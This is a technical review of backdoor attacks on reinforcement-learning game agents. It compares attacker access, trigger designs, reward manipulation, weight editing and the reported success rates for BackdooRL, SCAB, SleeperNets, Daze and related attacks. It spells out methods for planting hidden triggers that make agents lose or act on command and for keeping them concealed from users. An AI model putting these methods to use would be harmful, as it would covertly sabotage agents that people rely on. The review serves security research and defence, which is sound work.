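The training helped in every game, but by very different amounts. In Run to Goal with humanoids, it halved the time the agent must remember the trigger. In You Shall Not Pass, it cut that time by about nine steps, and an attacker could probably have succeeded without it. For the ants, it cut the time by 42 steps but still left more than 220, which is uncomfortably close to the limit that Wang and colleagues give for an LSTM's memory.

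They also checked the length of matches involving the finished backdoored agent. In a random sample of 500 games, most lasted 60 to 70 steps, and nearly all lasted between 40 and 100. Those lengths fit the humanoid games but not the ant games, where the specially trained failing policy took more than twice as long on average, so the sample is not evidence that the ants' memory lasts long enough.

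### Copying both behaviours into one network

The next step produces the recordings that the final network learns from. Wang and colleagues have the two-policy program play against a scripted opponent that usually plays to win. At each step, the opponent has a fixed probability of starting the trigger. If it starts, it carries out the whole sequence and then goes back to playing normally.

The resulting training data contains two kinds of recorded match. In some, the trigger never appears and the agent plays with ordinary competence. In the others, the opponent performs the trigger, and the agent switches to its failing policy and loses. The network learns from both kinds by behavioural cloning. Because the recordings do not label the trigger, the network has to distinguish them by the opponent's observed behaviour.

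With this method, the network does not have to discover how to win or how to lose, because it learns both from recordings, with the winning moves supplied by the winning policy. Wang and colleagues report that the network learned the backdoor stably after about 150 passes through the recordings. They implemented the whole attack in about 1,700 lines of Python.

Failing quickly makes the failing behaviour harder to copy, because it leaves fewer failing moves to learn from. Chen and colleagues, who rebuilt BackdooRL agents to test their own defence, trained each agent on 2,000 normal matches and 500 with the trigger. Suppose a normal match lasts 200 steps, the trigger lasts 25, and the agent then takes 54 steps to lose. The failing moves would make up only about 6% of the recorded steps, although a fifth of the matches contain a trigger. Cloning adds up the errors over all recorded steps, so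 a network that copied the normal moves well and the failing moves badly could still get a low total error. An attacker can reduce this problem by including more triggered matches, but that may make the agent's normal play worse.

### How often the backdoored agents lost

Wang and colleagues tested the finished agents in 1,000 games per setting. The trigger in all four games was the opponent standing still. It came at the start of the match, except in Sumo, where a delay of about 60 steps worked best because neither player can win without making contact. The figures below are win rates. The clean baseline comes from two normal agents playing each other without the trigger.

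| Game | Clean agent | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this in their abstract as a drop of 17% to 37%, meaning percentage points. The smallest drop, 17.2 points in Sumo, comes from an agent that did not win very often even without the trigger. Relative to the untriggered win rate, the trigger reduced the Sumo agent's wins by 61% and the ant's by only 52%, the least of the four. That would fit the idea that the ant's backdoor suffers from fading memory, but only one of the games uses ants, and ants differ from humanoids in other ways too. In Run to Goal with humanoids and in Sumo, most matches after the trigger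 ended in ties, so a drop in the agent's win rate does not always mean that the attacker won.

Without the trigger, the backdoored agent played about as well as the clean one in three of the games. Their win rates differed by at most 1.1 points, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2.2 points between two win rates near 50% when each comes from 1,000 games. In Sumo, the gap was 7.4 points, more than three times what chance typically produces. Wang and colleagues describe the untriggered agents as comparable to normal ones, which is too generous for Sumo.

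One possible reason is that the backdoored agent is oversensitive. Guo and colleagues found that their own backdoored Sumo humanoids often fell when the opponent did anything unusual, and an agent like that would sometimes fall even without the trigger. The detailed results are consistent with this, since the backdoored agent lost about as often as the clean one but tied 42.2% of its matches, compared with 34.4%. A fall before contact counts as a tie.

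Others have since rebuilt the attack, with mixed results. Yu and colleagues made backdoored agents for three of the games for their 2026 evaluation of BehaviorGuard, and played 1,000 rounds of each game. After the trigger, the agents' win rate fell from 48.7% to 18.3% in You Shall Not Pass, from 33.0% to 15.9% in Sumo and from 49.9% to 18.8% in Run to Goal with ants. These figures are close to the original ones, though the effect on the ants is somewhat larger.

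Chen and colleagues got a much weaker effect in Run to Goal with humanoids, the game where the original attack had done best. Their backdoored agents won 34.7% of matches against an opponent using triggers, compared with 47.0% for a benign agent. This 12-point difference is about a third of the drop that Wang and colleagues measured between triggered and untriggered play. The experiment was not an exact repetition, because Chen and colleagues used triggers such as bending a particular limb or short random sequences of actions. The result still suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the attacker's choices, even with the same training method and control over training.

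BackdooRL failed in Sumo with ants, a game that its original experiments had left out. While working on *PolicyCleanse*, Guo and colleagues tried dozens of times to make the attack work there, but the backdoored ant mostly stood still, so matches ran very long and many ended in ties. BackdooRL's creators told them that the ant is so stable in this game that both players stay where they are. The same stability hampers adversarial policies there too.

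A developer who controls all of the training might still find another way to make an ant lose at Sumo. The ant could presumably lose by walking out of the ring, and the threat model allows the developer to write that behaviour by hand and train the agent to imitate it. The failed attempts are therefore evidence against this particular recipe and its general method for learning to lose. They are weaker evidence that Sumo ants are safe from a malicious developer, who can keep trying until a version works.

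### Whether such an attacker needs a backdoor

Liu and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume, as earlier attacks do, that the attacker can read or change the victim's parameters, rewards or observations. BackdooRL limits the attacker to legal moves during a match, but it still gives the attacker full control of training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues criticise research on backdoors in reinforcement learning more generally for relying on full access to the training process. A stronger objection is that an attacker with so much access would not need a backdoor.

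The objection is convincing when the attacker has broken into the user's own systems. Someone who can rewrite the agent's weights on the day of the match could replace it with one that loses, instead of hiding a trigger in it weeks earlier and hoping to meet it as an opponent. An attacker who controls what the agent sees during the match has even less use for a backdoor.

BackdooRL's developer can do anything to the agent during training but loses access when the user takes delivery. The matches the developer cares about come after that, when the agent may be trading or competing on the user's behalf. If the developer delivered an agent that always played badly, the user would notice and get another one. The developer therefore needs a concealed backdoor, which lets the agent pass the user's tests and gives the developer some control after delivery.

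The developer also doesn't have to break into anything to get this access, because everyone has full control of training for the agents they train on their own computers. BackdooRL doesn't require the ability to train a strong player from scratch, since cloning only needs recordings of one. An attacker could download someone else's published agent, record its matches, clone it with a backdoor added and upload the copy under a new name, though getting people to use the copy would be harder than making it.

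It is less clear how often users would accept such a copy. Chen and colleagues say that practitioners increasingly take pre-trained policies from outside vendors and public repositories, because training their own requires a lot of data and work on rewards and settings. Most of the works they cite for this are about general-purpose models for robots and other control tasks. These works are good evidence that people reuse policies they did not train, but they don't show much about agents for competitive games or markets, where a firm might be more reluctant to let an outsider train the agent that plays for it. Yu and colleagues still assumed in 2026 that the attacker controls the whole training process and that the defender receives only the final policy. This shows that researchers still think the scenario is worth defending against, but not how common it is.

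A more difficult objection is that the developer could exploit the agent without planting a backdoor, by training an adversarial policy against their exact copy of it for as long as they like. In You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues' adversarial policy won 86% of its matches against an agent that nobody had tampered with, while the opponent of the triggered BackdooRL agent won 83%. The two experiments used different agents, so the three-point difference means little, but planting a backdoor did not produce a much higher win rate.

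The developer mostly gains convenience and secrecy during the match. Gleave and colleagues' opponent won without ever standing up, which any spectator would notice, whereas BackdooRL's opponent stands still for a short time and can then play normally. The developer can also choose the trigger in advance and does not depend on the agent having a useful natural weakness. However, planting a backdoor creates evidence. An adversarial policy leaves nothing in the agent for an investigator to find, while a developer who keeps recordings of the agent losing on purpose would have trouble explaining them. An attacker who sells an agent that already has a bad natural weakness might well do better to say nothing about it.

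Liu and colleagues also argue that an attacker does not need this much access. In their attack, the developer supplies only a practice opponent, and they report a peak success rate above 90% with 3% of the training data corrupted. However, the response they plant is a short, fixed list of actions, so this does not show that a practice opponent could teach a robot to keep losing until the match ends.

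## An attacker who only supplies a training opponent

Liu and colleagues call their practice-opponent attack the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack, or SCAB, and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

Like any other player, the supplied opponent sees only its own observations and reward and can make only legal moves. It cannot read or change the learner's rewards, observations or weights, and the attacker has no influence over which algorithm or network the user picks. After training, the attacker has no contact with the agent until someone who knows the trigger plays against it.

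Low-access attacks on learning agents existed before SCAB. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can only add messages to what the victim observes. It cannot alter the game or the rewards, or even see what the victim does. The attacker could still influence training and later use the messages to control the trained agent. But the victim has to accept the messages, and a trading agent has no reason to accept a stream of extra numbers from a stranger. An agent playing a match can hardly avoid observing its opponent's moves.

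Researchers have been slow to design defences for this narrower threat model. Yu and colleagues describe SCAB in their review of attacks, but they defend against an attacker who controls all of training. Assuming this stronger attacker is safer for a detector that examines only the finished agent, but it ignores two advantages of the user in SCAB's threat model, who has a complete training record and can train again.

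### Bad play as payment

An attacker who controls the rewards can directly reward the learner for the planted actions, but SCAB's attacker has to do this through the opponent's play. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistakes raise the learner's return, so the opponent can reward the planted actions by playing badly after the learner responds to the trigger with them. The user's own reward function records the gain, and the user's own algorithm then makes those actions more likely.

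Every reward in the user's records is therefore genuine. Because the training opponent is fixed, its behavior is part of the environment's transition function, and the agent has correctly learned that doing nothing after the trigger earns reward there. This is false only against later opponents, who will show the trigger but won't reward the agent for doing nothing.

A simple inequality shows when obedience pays. Suppose the planted response lasts $g$ steps and costs the learner $C(s)$ in lost reward if it starts in state $s$. Let $B$ be the value of the opponent's bad play at the moment it begins. The opponent pays with probability $h$ if the learner obeyed and, by mistake, with probability $f$ if it did not. The learner does better by obeying when

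$$(h - f)\,\gamma^{g} B > C(s)$$

For a four-step response in Pong with a reward worth one point, $\gamma = 0.99$, $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the left-hand side is about 0.77 points. Idling for four steps while the ball is travelling away loses the agent almost nothing, so obeying is worthwhile. If the ball is about to arrive and idling means missing it, the agent could lose a full point or more, and obeying is not worthwhile.

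An agent that maximised its return perfectly would never accept a loss larger than the reward it had learned to expect in exchange, so one trigger in a later match could do only limited damage. Real agents maximise return imperfectly, which helps the attacker. For example, a network that has learned to idle when the ball is far away may also idle when the ball is close.

The same reasoning suggests that a training opponent cannot use rewards given through play to teach the behaviour BackdooRL plants, which is losing the whole match. In Run to Goal, the reward that matters comes at the end of the match, so the opponent has no later chance to make up for the agent's loss. A training opponent could reward a robot for pausing for a second, but it would struggle to reward one for lying down until the other side had won.

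### Four modes and a detector

The SCAB opponent is a program that moves between four modes.

| Mode | What the opponent does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Plays normally and tries to win | At each step, a small chance of starting the trigger |
| Triggering | Performs the trigger moves | Starts observing when the moves are complete |
| Observing | Checks whether the learner performs the planted response | Starts rewarding if it did; otherwise returns to winning |
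| Rewarding | Plays to lose | Returns to winning after the payment |

The opponent sees only the effects of the learner's actions, so Liu and colleagues give it a detector, a network that estimates the learner's move from the opponent's own observations. The attacker can train this network in advance on recorded games in which the attacker controls both players and so knows every move.

Some moves look alike, so the opponent can misjudge whether the learner obeyed. If a Pong paddle is already at the top of the screen, for example, pressing "up" and pressing nothing can produce the same picture. By the inequality above, with $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, the expected reward for obeying falls from 0.77 points to 0.19, although the opponent gives away the same number of points for each reward. With a detector this poor, most rewards teach the learner nothing about the trigger.

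An opponent limited to legal moves also has little room to punish disobedience, so it has to rely mainly on rewarding obedience. It already plays to win for most of the match, so a learner that ignores the trigger goes back to facing a competent opponent. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does use punishment, but its attacker supplies the simulator and can replace the learner's moves with random ones.

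### Losing to a learner of unknown skill

Training an opponent to lose on purpose can be hard because the attacker does not know whom it will have to lose to. The learner starts as a beginner and changes throughout training, and the attacker never sees its policy. BackdooRL's failing policy only had to lose to one fixed, competent player. A policy trained that way might reliably lose points to a good Pong player but lose hardly any to a beginner, which would be a problem early in training.

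Liu and colleagues handle this with a max-min objective. In the notation used earlier for Nash equilibria, with the learner as player 1, it is

$$\pi_{\text{lose}} = \arg\max_{\pi_2}\,\min_{\pi_1}\, V^1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The inner minimum is the gain of the learner that would benefit least from a given losing policy. The outer maximum selects the losing policy that makes this smallest gain as large as possible. PATROL's equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff for the player who uses it, whereas the opponent here tries to guarantee one for the learner.

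The rules of the game limit the reward an opponent can guarantee the learner. In Surround, the opponent can steer into a wall and hand over a point whatever the learner does. In Boxing, the opponent can stand within reach and drop its guard, but the learner still has to throw a punch. In Pong, the opponent can move its paddle out of the way, but it gains the point if the learner fails to return the ball. Refusing to serve does not help either, because the penalty for a late serve gives the other player nothing. So however well the attacker trains a losing policy for Pong, it cannot give points to a learner that never hits the ball.

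### What another player can and cannot teach

SCAB's experiments show that the method works in some games, but not that an opponent can teach whatever behaviour the attacker chooses. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studied the general problem two years earlier. In that paper, the attacker controls the policy of the other agent in the environment, called the peer, and tries to make a target policy the learner's best response while changing the peer's usual behaviour as little as possible.

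In a one-round example, the peer plays $a$ or $b$, and the learner can play $a$, play $b$ or do nothing. The learner gets 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed amount $r$ between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. Normally the peer always plays $a$, so the learner should too.

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to do nothing, which earns a reward of $r$. The peer can make guessing less attractive by randomizing its moves, but even if it plays each move half the time, the learner earns 0.5 on average by guessing. So doing nothing can be the best choice by a margin $\epsilon$ only if $r \geq 0.5 + \epsilon$. If $r$ is 0.3, no peer policy can make doing nothing the best choice. An attacker who could edit the rewards would raise $r$ to $1 + \epsilon$.

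Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any peer policy can force a given target is NP-hard in general. An attacker who can change the rewards without limit can always force the target, but an attacker who gives up access to the rewards loses that guarantee.

SCAB avoids the limit in the small example because its opponent acts again after seeing what the learner did. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, by contrast, the peer's move depends only on the current state. Suppose the example has a second round, $r$ is still 0.3, and the peer can remember the first round. The peer flips a fair coin in round one. In round two, it always plays $a$ if the learner did nothing in round one, and otherwise it flips the coin again. Doing nothing and then playing $a$ earns $0.3 + 1 = 1.3$, while guessing in both rounds earns 1.0 on average, so the learner now does best by doing nothing in round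 one, which is the round the attacker cares about.

The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, but an attacker targeting one game only needs a method that works for that game. The attacker can test the attack on its own learners before releasing the opponent. But a successful test is evidence only about that game and similar learners, and the result may differ if the user trains with different rewards. For example, if the user gave the learner a bonus for constant movement, a learner that responded to the opponent by doing nothing would miss that bonus.

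### Choosing when to show the trigger

After training, an opponent has to decide when to use the backdoor. Four idle steps in Pong can lose a point or make no difference, depending on where the ball is. Liu and colleagues therefore train a separate network to decide when the opponent should show the trigger, and the opponent otherwise plays its ordinary policy.

This separation makes the backdoor easier to use, because a strong player can keep its own policy and add the timing network without being retrained around the trigger. The attacker can also develop that network without access to the user's agent, by planting the same backdoor in a practice victim and treating that victim as part of a fixed environment. How well the timing works against the user's agent depends on how closely the practice victim resembles it.

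The best moment to use the trigger is when the expected damage is highest, which is not always when the agent is most likely to obey. If the agent obeys in state $s$ with probability $q(s)$, and obeying does damage $C(s)$, the expected damage is $q(s)\,C(s)$. Suppose a Pong agent obeys 90% of the time when the ball is far away, where idling loses 0.02 points on average, but only 30% of the time when the ball is close, where idling loses a whole point. The expected damage is 0.018 points when the ball is far away and 0.3 when it is close. A good timing network would therefore choose the moment when the ball is close, even though this lowers the trigger success rate.

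The trigger success rate measures how reliably the agent learned the response. The fall in return also depends on when and how often the opponent uses the trigger. Liu and colleagues report both measures, and a defence could reduce one much more than the other.

### Results in three Atari games

Liu and colleagues tested SCAB in Pong, Boxing and Surround, on agents trained with PPO or DQN, using CNNs or LSTMs. In Boxing, a PPO agent with an LSTM performed the planted response after 91.3% of triggers. In Pong, a PPO agent with a CNN did so after only 34.4%. The backdoor could therefore be much weaker with a different game or network.

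A backdoor with a success rate of 34.4% can still be useful to an attacker who can trigger it repeatedly. If attempts are independent, three triggers give about a 72% chance of at least one success, and a Pong match allows many more. The backdoor would be a poor choice for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

Memory helps the attack because the learner has to connect events several steps apart: the trigger, its own response and the opponent's later mistakes. An LSTM can remember that a trigger has just ended and how much of the response it has completed. The CNN's ten-frame input still contains a four-step trigger during the response, but the trigger's position changes at every step, and the network has to recognise it in each position. The trigger may have left the input by the time the reward arrives.

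Closer interaction between the players also helps the attacker. In Boxing, an agent has to watch its opponent constantly, so a network that plays well already picks up small changes in the opponent's behaviour. A Pong agent can do well by following the ball and largely ignoring the other paddle. Rewards also come sooner in Boxing, where a single punch scores. In Pong, the ball first has to cross the screen, and the longer the delay, the harder it is for the agent to connect the point with its earlier actions.

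The choice of trigger may add to the difficulty in Pong, where a paddle often stays still for a few steps in normal play because the ball is elsewhere. A learner would see many apparent triggers that the opponent did not intend and does not reward. Freezing is more unusual in boxing. An attacker could choose a stranger sequence of paddle moves, but someone watching the training matches might be more likely to notice it.

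In Boxing, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when triggers filled 30% of play. If the response is as long as the trigger and the agent obeys 91.3% of the time, it spends about 27% of the match carrying out the planted actions. The return falls by much more than that, 84%, because it is the agent's score minus the opponent's, and during the planted actions the agent scores less and the opponent can score more.

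Even so, the victim outscored its opponent on average, so the attack might well not satisfy an attacker who only wanted to win the match. For a trading agent, though, losing 84% of its profit would be very damaging even if it never made a loss. Part of the fall might also come from the opponent's unfamiliar style of play. Researchers can check this by showing the same triggers to an agent without the backdoor.

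### What "3% of training" means

In the SCAB algorithm, the opponent has a 3% probability of starting a trigger at any given step in winning mode. Liu and colleagues describe SCAB as corrupting only 3% of the training data, but that is a different quantity, because each trigger and each response takes several steps.

At that probability, the opponent plays normally for about 33 steps between triggers. With a four-step trigger and a four-step response, as in Pong, a full cycle lasts about 41 steps, not counting any steps the opponent spends deliberately losing as a reward. Trigger moves then make up about 10% of play, and triggers and responses together about 20%. The losing steps change the mix further. For trigger moves to make up just 3% of play, again leaving out the losing steps, the opponent would have to start a trigger at only about 0.8% of its winning-mode steps.

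If the experiments follow the published algorithm, the attack affects considerably more than 3% of the learner's experience. The attack is no less feasible for an opponent that plays every training match, but the higher rate matters to a user deciding how suspicious to be of a few odd moves, and to anyone comparing poisoning rates across papers.

Liu and colleagues compared SCAB with BackdooRL at a poisoning rate of 3%. SCAB reached a trigger success rate of 91.3% and BackdooRL 93.6%. The gap is small, considering that BackdooRL's attacker controls all of training. It is also too small to rank the methods with much confidence, since two tables elsewhere in the paper give different figures for the same combination of trigger and response.

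The comparison covers a task that suits SCAB, teaching an agent a short response. BackdooRL's original goal was to make an ant lose at Run to Goal, for which Wang and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 10% to 40%. At 10%, the ant still won 44.2% of matches after the trigger, not far below the 49.9% it won without the trigger in their main experiment. At 40%, it won 26.0%. In Liu and colleagues' test, 3% was enough to plant a brief response. The games and networks differ, and the two papers may not count poisoned data in the same way, but the contrast suggests that much of SCAB's success at a low rate comes from teaching a less demanding behavior.

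### When the user has several opponents

Users often train against more than one opponent, as Bansal and colleagues did. If the downloaded opponent is only one of several, the learner sees the attacker's trigger less often, and some of the honest opponents may make the trigger moves by accident without rewarding the learner for responding as the attacker wants.

Suppose the malicious opponent plays a fifth of the training matches and shows about 24 triggers per 1,000 steps, roughly the rate worked out above. Across all training, that gives nearly five real triggers per 1,000 steps. If the honest opponents happen to stand still for four steps in a row five times per 1,000 steps of their own matches, they add another four apparent triggers. Obeying is then rewarded after only about 55% of the sequences that look like triggers, so the learner's incentive to obey falls by almost half.

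An LSTM agent might solve this by recognising its opponents. It could learn to obey only when an opponent also moves like the malicious one, which would protect it against later opponents with a different style. Or it might ignore differences in style and obey every opponent. The inequality does not show which is more likely.

Liu and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question either. The paper refers to two appendices for tests with diverse opponents, but one covers further training against normal players and the other covers Volleyball Pong, which has four players. Neither mixes the malicious opponent with honest ones from the start of training. That experiment would take few resources to run, and it seems the most useful of the missing tests for someone deciding how to train an agent safely.

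### What the user has to download

The attack also depends on the form in which the attacker supplies the opponent. Liu and colleagues admit that their opponent has to track its reward and switch between modes, which a plain network file cannot do, so the user has to run a program.

People share game-playing agents as single network files. For example, the Hugging Face model-sharing site hosts *MLAgents-SoccerTwos*, a football-playing agent from the maker of the Unity game engine, as a 1.76 MB network file with a short description and a settings file. The site's scanner marked the network file as suspicious, but a file scan cannot detect whether an agent will lose on purpose. A SCAB opponent in its published form would need much more than this file, including a separate policy for losing, a detector and code to switch between policies.

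Wang and colleagues assume that the user can spot odd program structure. Such a user might well catch SCAB, because the code would show an opponent that sometimes stops trying to win, depending on what the other player has just done, and this is hard to explain innocently. SCAB needs much less access to the learner than BackdooRL, but the published version leaves visible in its code the kind of branch that BackdooRL hides in a network.

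Users may be less careful with a practice opponent than with the agent they plan to deploy, but running a stranger's code without inspecting it exposes them to more serious attacks than SCAB. Some model files, including those in Python's pickle format, can run arbitrary code when loaded, and attackers have used this to steal credentials. Code that runs freely on the training machine might also change the learner's rewards or weights directly. The assumption that an attacker can only make legal moves makes most sense when the user isolates the opponent's code from the training process but doesn't read it.

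A hosted opponent fits this description better. The developer keeps the program on a server, and the user sends it observations and receives moves, so the user has no code to inspect. The developer can use the four-mode program unchanged. The main drawback is that training is slow, though still practical. If each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, 10 million training steps take about 56 hours, or three and a half hours with 16 games running at once.

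The attacker could also use BackdooRL's method and train a single LSTM to imitate the four-mode opponent. The LSTM would have to keep the current mode in its memory and learn from the screen when to reward the learner. Any mistakes would reduce the gap between $h$ and $f$, and with it the learner's incentive to obey. The attack would then fit in a network file, but Liu and colleagues' success rates would no longer apply.

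It is also unclear how many users download opponents to train against. Liu and colleagues call the practice common. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes a tool, AI vs. AI, that matches publicly shared agents against one another and ranks them. This shows that people let their agents play against strangers' agents, but the tool is for evaluation, when an agent has normally stopped learning. The same course says that an agent for its multi-agent exercise can be trained on a simple laptop in four to eight hours. With requirements that low, a user can make their own opponents. Downloading one becomes more attractive when training a good opponent takes much more time or computing power, but the user then also has the least to compare it with.

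## Attackers with access to rewards, simulators, stored data or finished weights

BackdooRL assumes that the attacker is the developer, who controls all of the training, while the attacker in SCAB is an opponent who controls only its own moves. Other researchers have studied attackers with intermediate control, who can change part of what an agent learns from, and attackers who alter an agent after training. Almost all of this work concerns single-agent tasks such as Atari games, driving exercises and simulated robots. None of the teams below tested its attack in a match between two trained players, and the closest any came was Pong against the game's built-in opponent.

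### Changing what the agent sees and earns

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) made one of the earliest attacks of this kind. At regular intervals during training, they drew a small grey square in the corner of the Atari screen and overwrote the reward that followed. The agent received +1 if it took the target action, which the attacker had chosen, and −1 otherwise.

A strong attacker trains the agent on the user's behalf, as a cloud provider might, and can replace the agent's actions, observations and rewards. A weak attacker sees the agent's actions but can change only the observations and rewards, for example by tampering with the simulator.

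In a 2020 version of the work, Kiourti and colleagues changed 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In all five games they tested, the agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the square appeared. In Breakout, the attack failed when they concentrated all 20,000 changes at the beginning, middle or end of training. It also failed when they rewarded the target action with +1 but did not penalize the others with −1.

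### Editing episodes after they end

TrojDRL's attacker has to decide at each step whether to interfere, before knowing how the game will turn out. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea call this an inner-loop attack in *SleeperNets* (2024). In the inner loop, the agent observes, acts and collects a reward. In the slower outer loop, the learning algorithm uses finished episodes to update the policy. An outer-loop attacker waits for an episode to end, reads the whole record and edits it before the algorithm learns from it.

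SleeperNets uses this hindsight to set the reward. On a step where the attacker has inserted the trigger, the recorded reward becomes

$$R'(a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a^+$ is the target action, the first term is 1 if the agent took it and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the expected return from the next state. When the learning algorithm works out what the action was worth, it adds $\gamma V(s')$ back. The future cancels, leaving a value of 1 for the target action and 0 for anything else, however disastrous the target action really is. The attacker estimates $V(s')$ from the rewards that came later in the same episode. In six single-agent tasks, one of them a Bitcoin trading simulation, SleeperNets produced the target action 100% of the time, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return.

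The drawback of SleeperNets is that its edited rewards can be very large. Suppose an agent can either end the game at once with no reward or carry on and earn one point at every later step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, carrying on is worth 99 points. To teach the agent to quit, SleeperNets has to record a reward of −99 for carrying on. Many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range. If that range is 0 to 1, the attacker can offer at most one point for quitting, which is far too little to outweigh the 99 points from carrying on.

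Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by changing the recorded action as well. The attacker finds a step where the agent carried on, inserts the trigger, and relabels the action as "quit" with a reward of 1. The agent's records now contain a quit followed by 99 points, for a total of 100. The learning algorithm cannot detect that the agent never quit at that step.

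The Q-Incept attack trains its own value network on the same episodes to find steps where the agent's action was unusually good or bad. In Frogger, with 0.3% of steps altered and all rewards kept within the range already seen, Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 4.4% for TrojDRL and 0% for SleeperNets. SleeperNets reached 45.9% with only 0.1% of steps altered, so too few changes alone don't explain its failure. In a motorway merging task, Q-Incept reached 61.6% with 10% of steps altered. All seven tasks tested had a single agent.

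Kiourti and colleagues had also restricted their attacker to the normal range of rewards, which they scaled to between −1 and +1. But in a game like Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, a penalty of −1 still stands out.

Rathbun and colleagues first maintained, in *SleeperNets*, that the outer loop needs no more access than the inner loop. In the later *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, they describe it as more invasive, often requiring malware that can reach the training machine's memory. The later account is more convincing, because a simulator that also calculates rewards can carry out TrojDRL's weak attack but cannot alter episodes the user has already stored. *SleeperNets* defends its assumption about access by citing 5,175 breaches in a 2024 Verizon report, but a breach that exposes a company's data need not give anyone control of a training run.

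### A simulator that never touches the rewards

Many simulators take an action and return the next state, and the user's own code calculates the reward. A dishonest developer of such a simulator cannot see or change rewards, and may not know the user's task. Rathbun and colleagues designed the Daze attack for this situation.

Daze punishes disobedience by taking away the agent's control. Occasionally, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator ignores the action and returns the same state without the trigger, so the agent loses no reward by complying. If the agent does something else, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps and marks the observations to signal that something is wrong. The number of random steps increases with the distance between the agent's response and the target action. Random actions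 nearly always earn less reward than deliberate ones, and the user's own code records the lower reward.

Daze used an extra number in the observation as its trigger. With triggers in 1% of states, it succeeded between 92.4% and 98.5% of the time in three MuJoCo tasks. TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which can both rewrite rewards, did far worse in those tasks. But the researchers had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions, and SleeperNets succeeded every time in Atari games. The comparison therefore shows that the adapted versions worked poorly, but it is only weak evidence about the value of reward access.

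Another of Daze's tasks is a little closer to a two-player game. A robot has to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and after the trigger it drives straight ahead. But the other robot follows a fixed policy and is not trying to cause a crash.

### A tampered library and edited weights

Vyas and colleagues put the backdoor into software that the user downloads. Their TrojanentRL attack is hidden in the rollout buffer, a library component that holds the agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. The tampered buffer changes observations and rewards, much as TrojDRL's weak attacker does. If a user suspects the agent and retrains it from scratch with a different network, the new agent will also be backdoored as long as the buffer stays in place.

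TrojanentRL succeeded 97.2% of the time in single-agent Pong but only 23% to 31% of the time in three of the other five Atari games. Where the attack is hidden may not explain the low rates, because TrojDRL reached only 26.9% in Breakout when Vyas and colleagues reran it, whereas Kiourti and colleagues had reported at least 99%.

Vyas and colleagues say that TrojanentRL needs much less privilege than earlier attacks. The attacker does gain access more easily, because the user installs the malicious library. But the library runs inside the training program, where it could usually read and change the weights too, so the attacker is less limited than Vyas and colleagues suggest.

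Their other attack, InfrectroRL, needs no access to training or its data. The attacker downloads a finished agent, edits its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. One neuron in the first layer becomes a switch that responds only to the trigger's pixels. If $s_n$ is the brightness of pixel $n$, $\Delta_n$ its brightness in the trigger and $w_n$ the neuron's weight for it, the switch's output works out as

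$$q(s) = \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \sum_n |w_n (s_n - \Delta_n)|\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The attacker picks each $\Delta_n$ at whichever end of the brightness range suits its weight, so any departure from the trigger lowers the output. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, $\lambda = 0.1$ and every weight equal to 1 or −1, the trigger pixels can be off by less than 0.1 in total before the switch stays off. Later layers amplify the signal until the target action wins. The edit takes minutes, and it worked more than 99% of the time in all six Atari games, again with one agent.

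### Which attacker has more access

Access A is weaker than access B if B permits everything A permits, at the same points in time, and more. An attacker with access B can therefore run any attack designed for access A.

| Attack | Reads | Changes | When | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdooRL | Everything in training | Everything in training | Until delivery | Two-player robot games |
| TrojDRL, strong | Observations, actions, rewards | Observations, actions, rewards | At each step | One agent |
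| TrojDRL, weak | Observations, actions, rewards | Observations, rewards | At each step | One agent |
| SleeperNets | Finished episodes | Observations, rewards | After each episode | One agent |
| Q-Incept | Finished episodes | Observations, actions, rewards within the normal range | After each episode | One agent |
| Daze | Simulator states, the agent's actions | Observations, which actions take effect | At each step | One agent |
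| TrojanentRL | Stored experience | Observations, rewards | Whenever the user trains with the library | One agent |
| InfrectroRL | Finished weights | Finished weights | After training | One agent |
| SCAB | The opponent's own observations and reward | The opponent's moves | During practice matches | Two-player Atari games |

A few of these attackers can be ranked by access. BackdooRL's developer has more access than TrojDRL's strong attacker, who has more than TrojDRL's weak one. The developer also has more access than SCAB's attacker and could, among other things, supply a practice opponent.

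Most other pairs of attackers cannot be ranked by access. The SleeperNets attacker can record rewards of any size but does not change actions, while the Q-Incept attacker changes actions but limits the rewards. Even BackdooRL's developer does not have every kind of access, because they lose their influence once they deliver the agent, whereas the TrojanentRL attacker can still influence the agent if the user later retrains it.

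As the papers define them, neither a malicious simulator nor a malicious opponent is strictly more powerful. Daze's simulator can scramble the learner's own moves, which no opponent can do. SCAB's opponent knows what game it is playing and receives a reward for it, and Daze's attacker has neither advantage. However, an attacker who built a simulator for one particular two-player game could also override the opponent's moves, and would then have nearly all the advantages of a malicious opponent.

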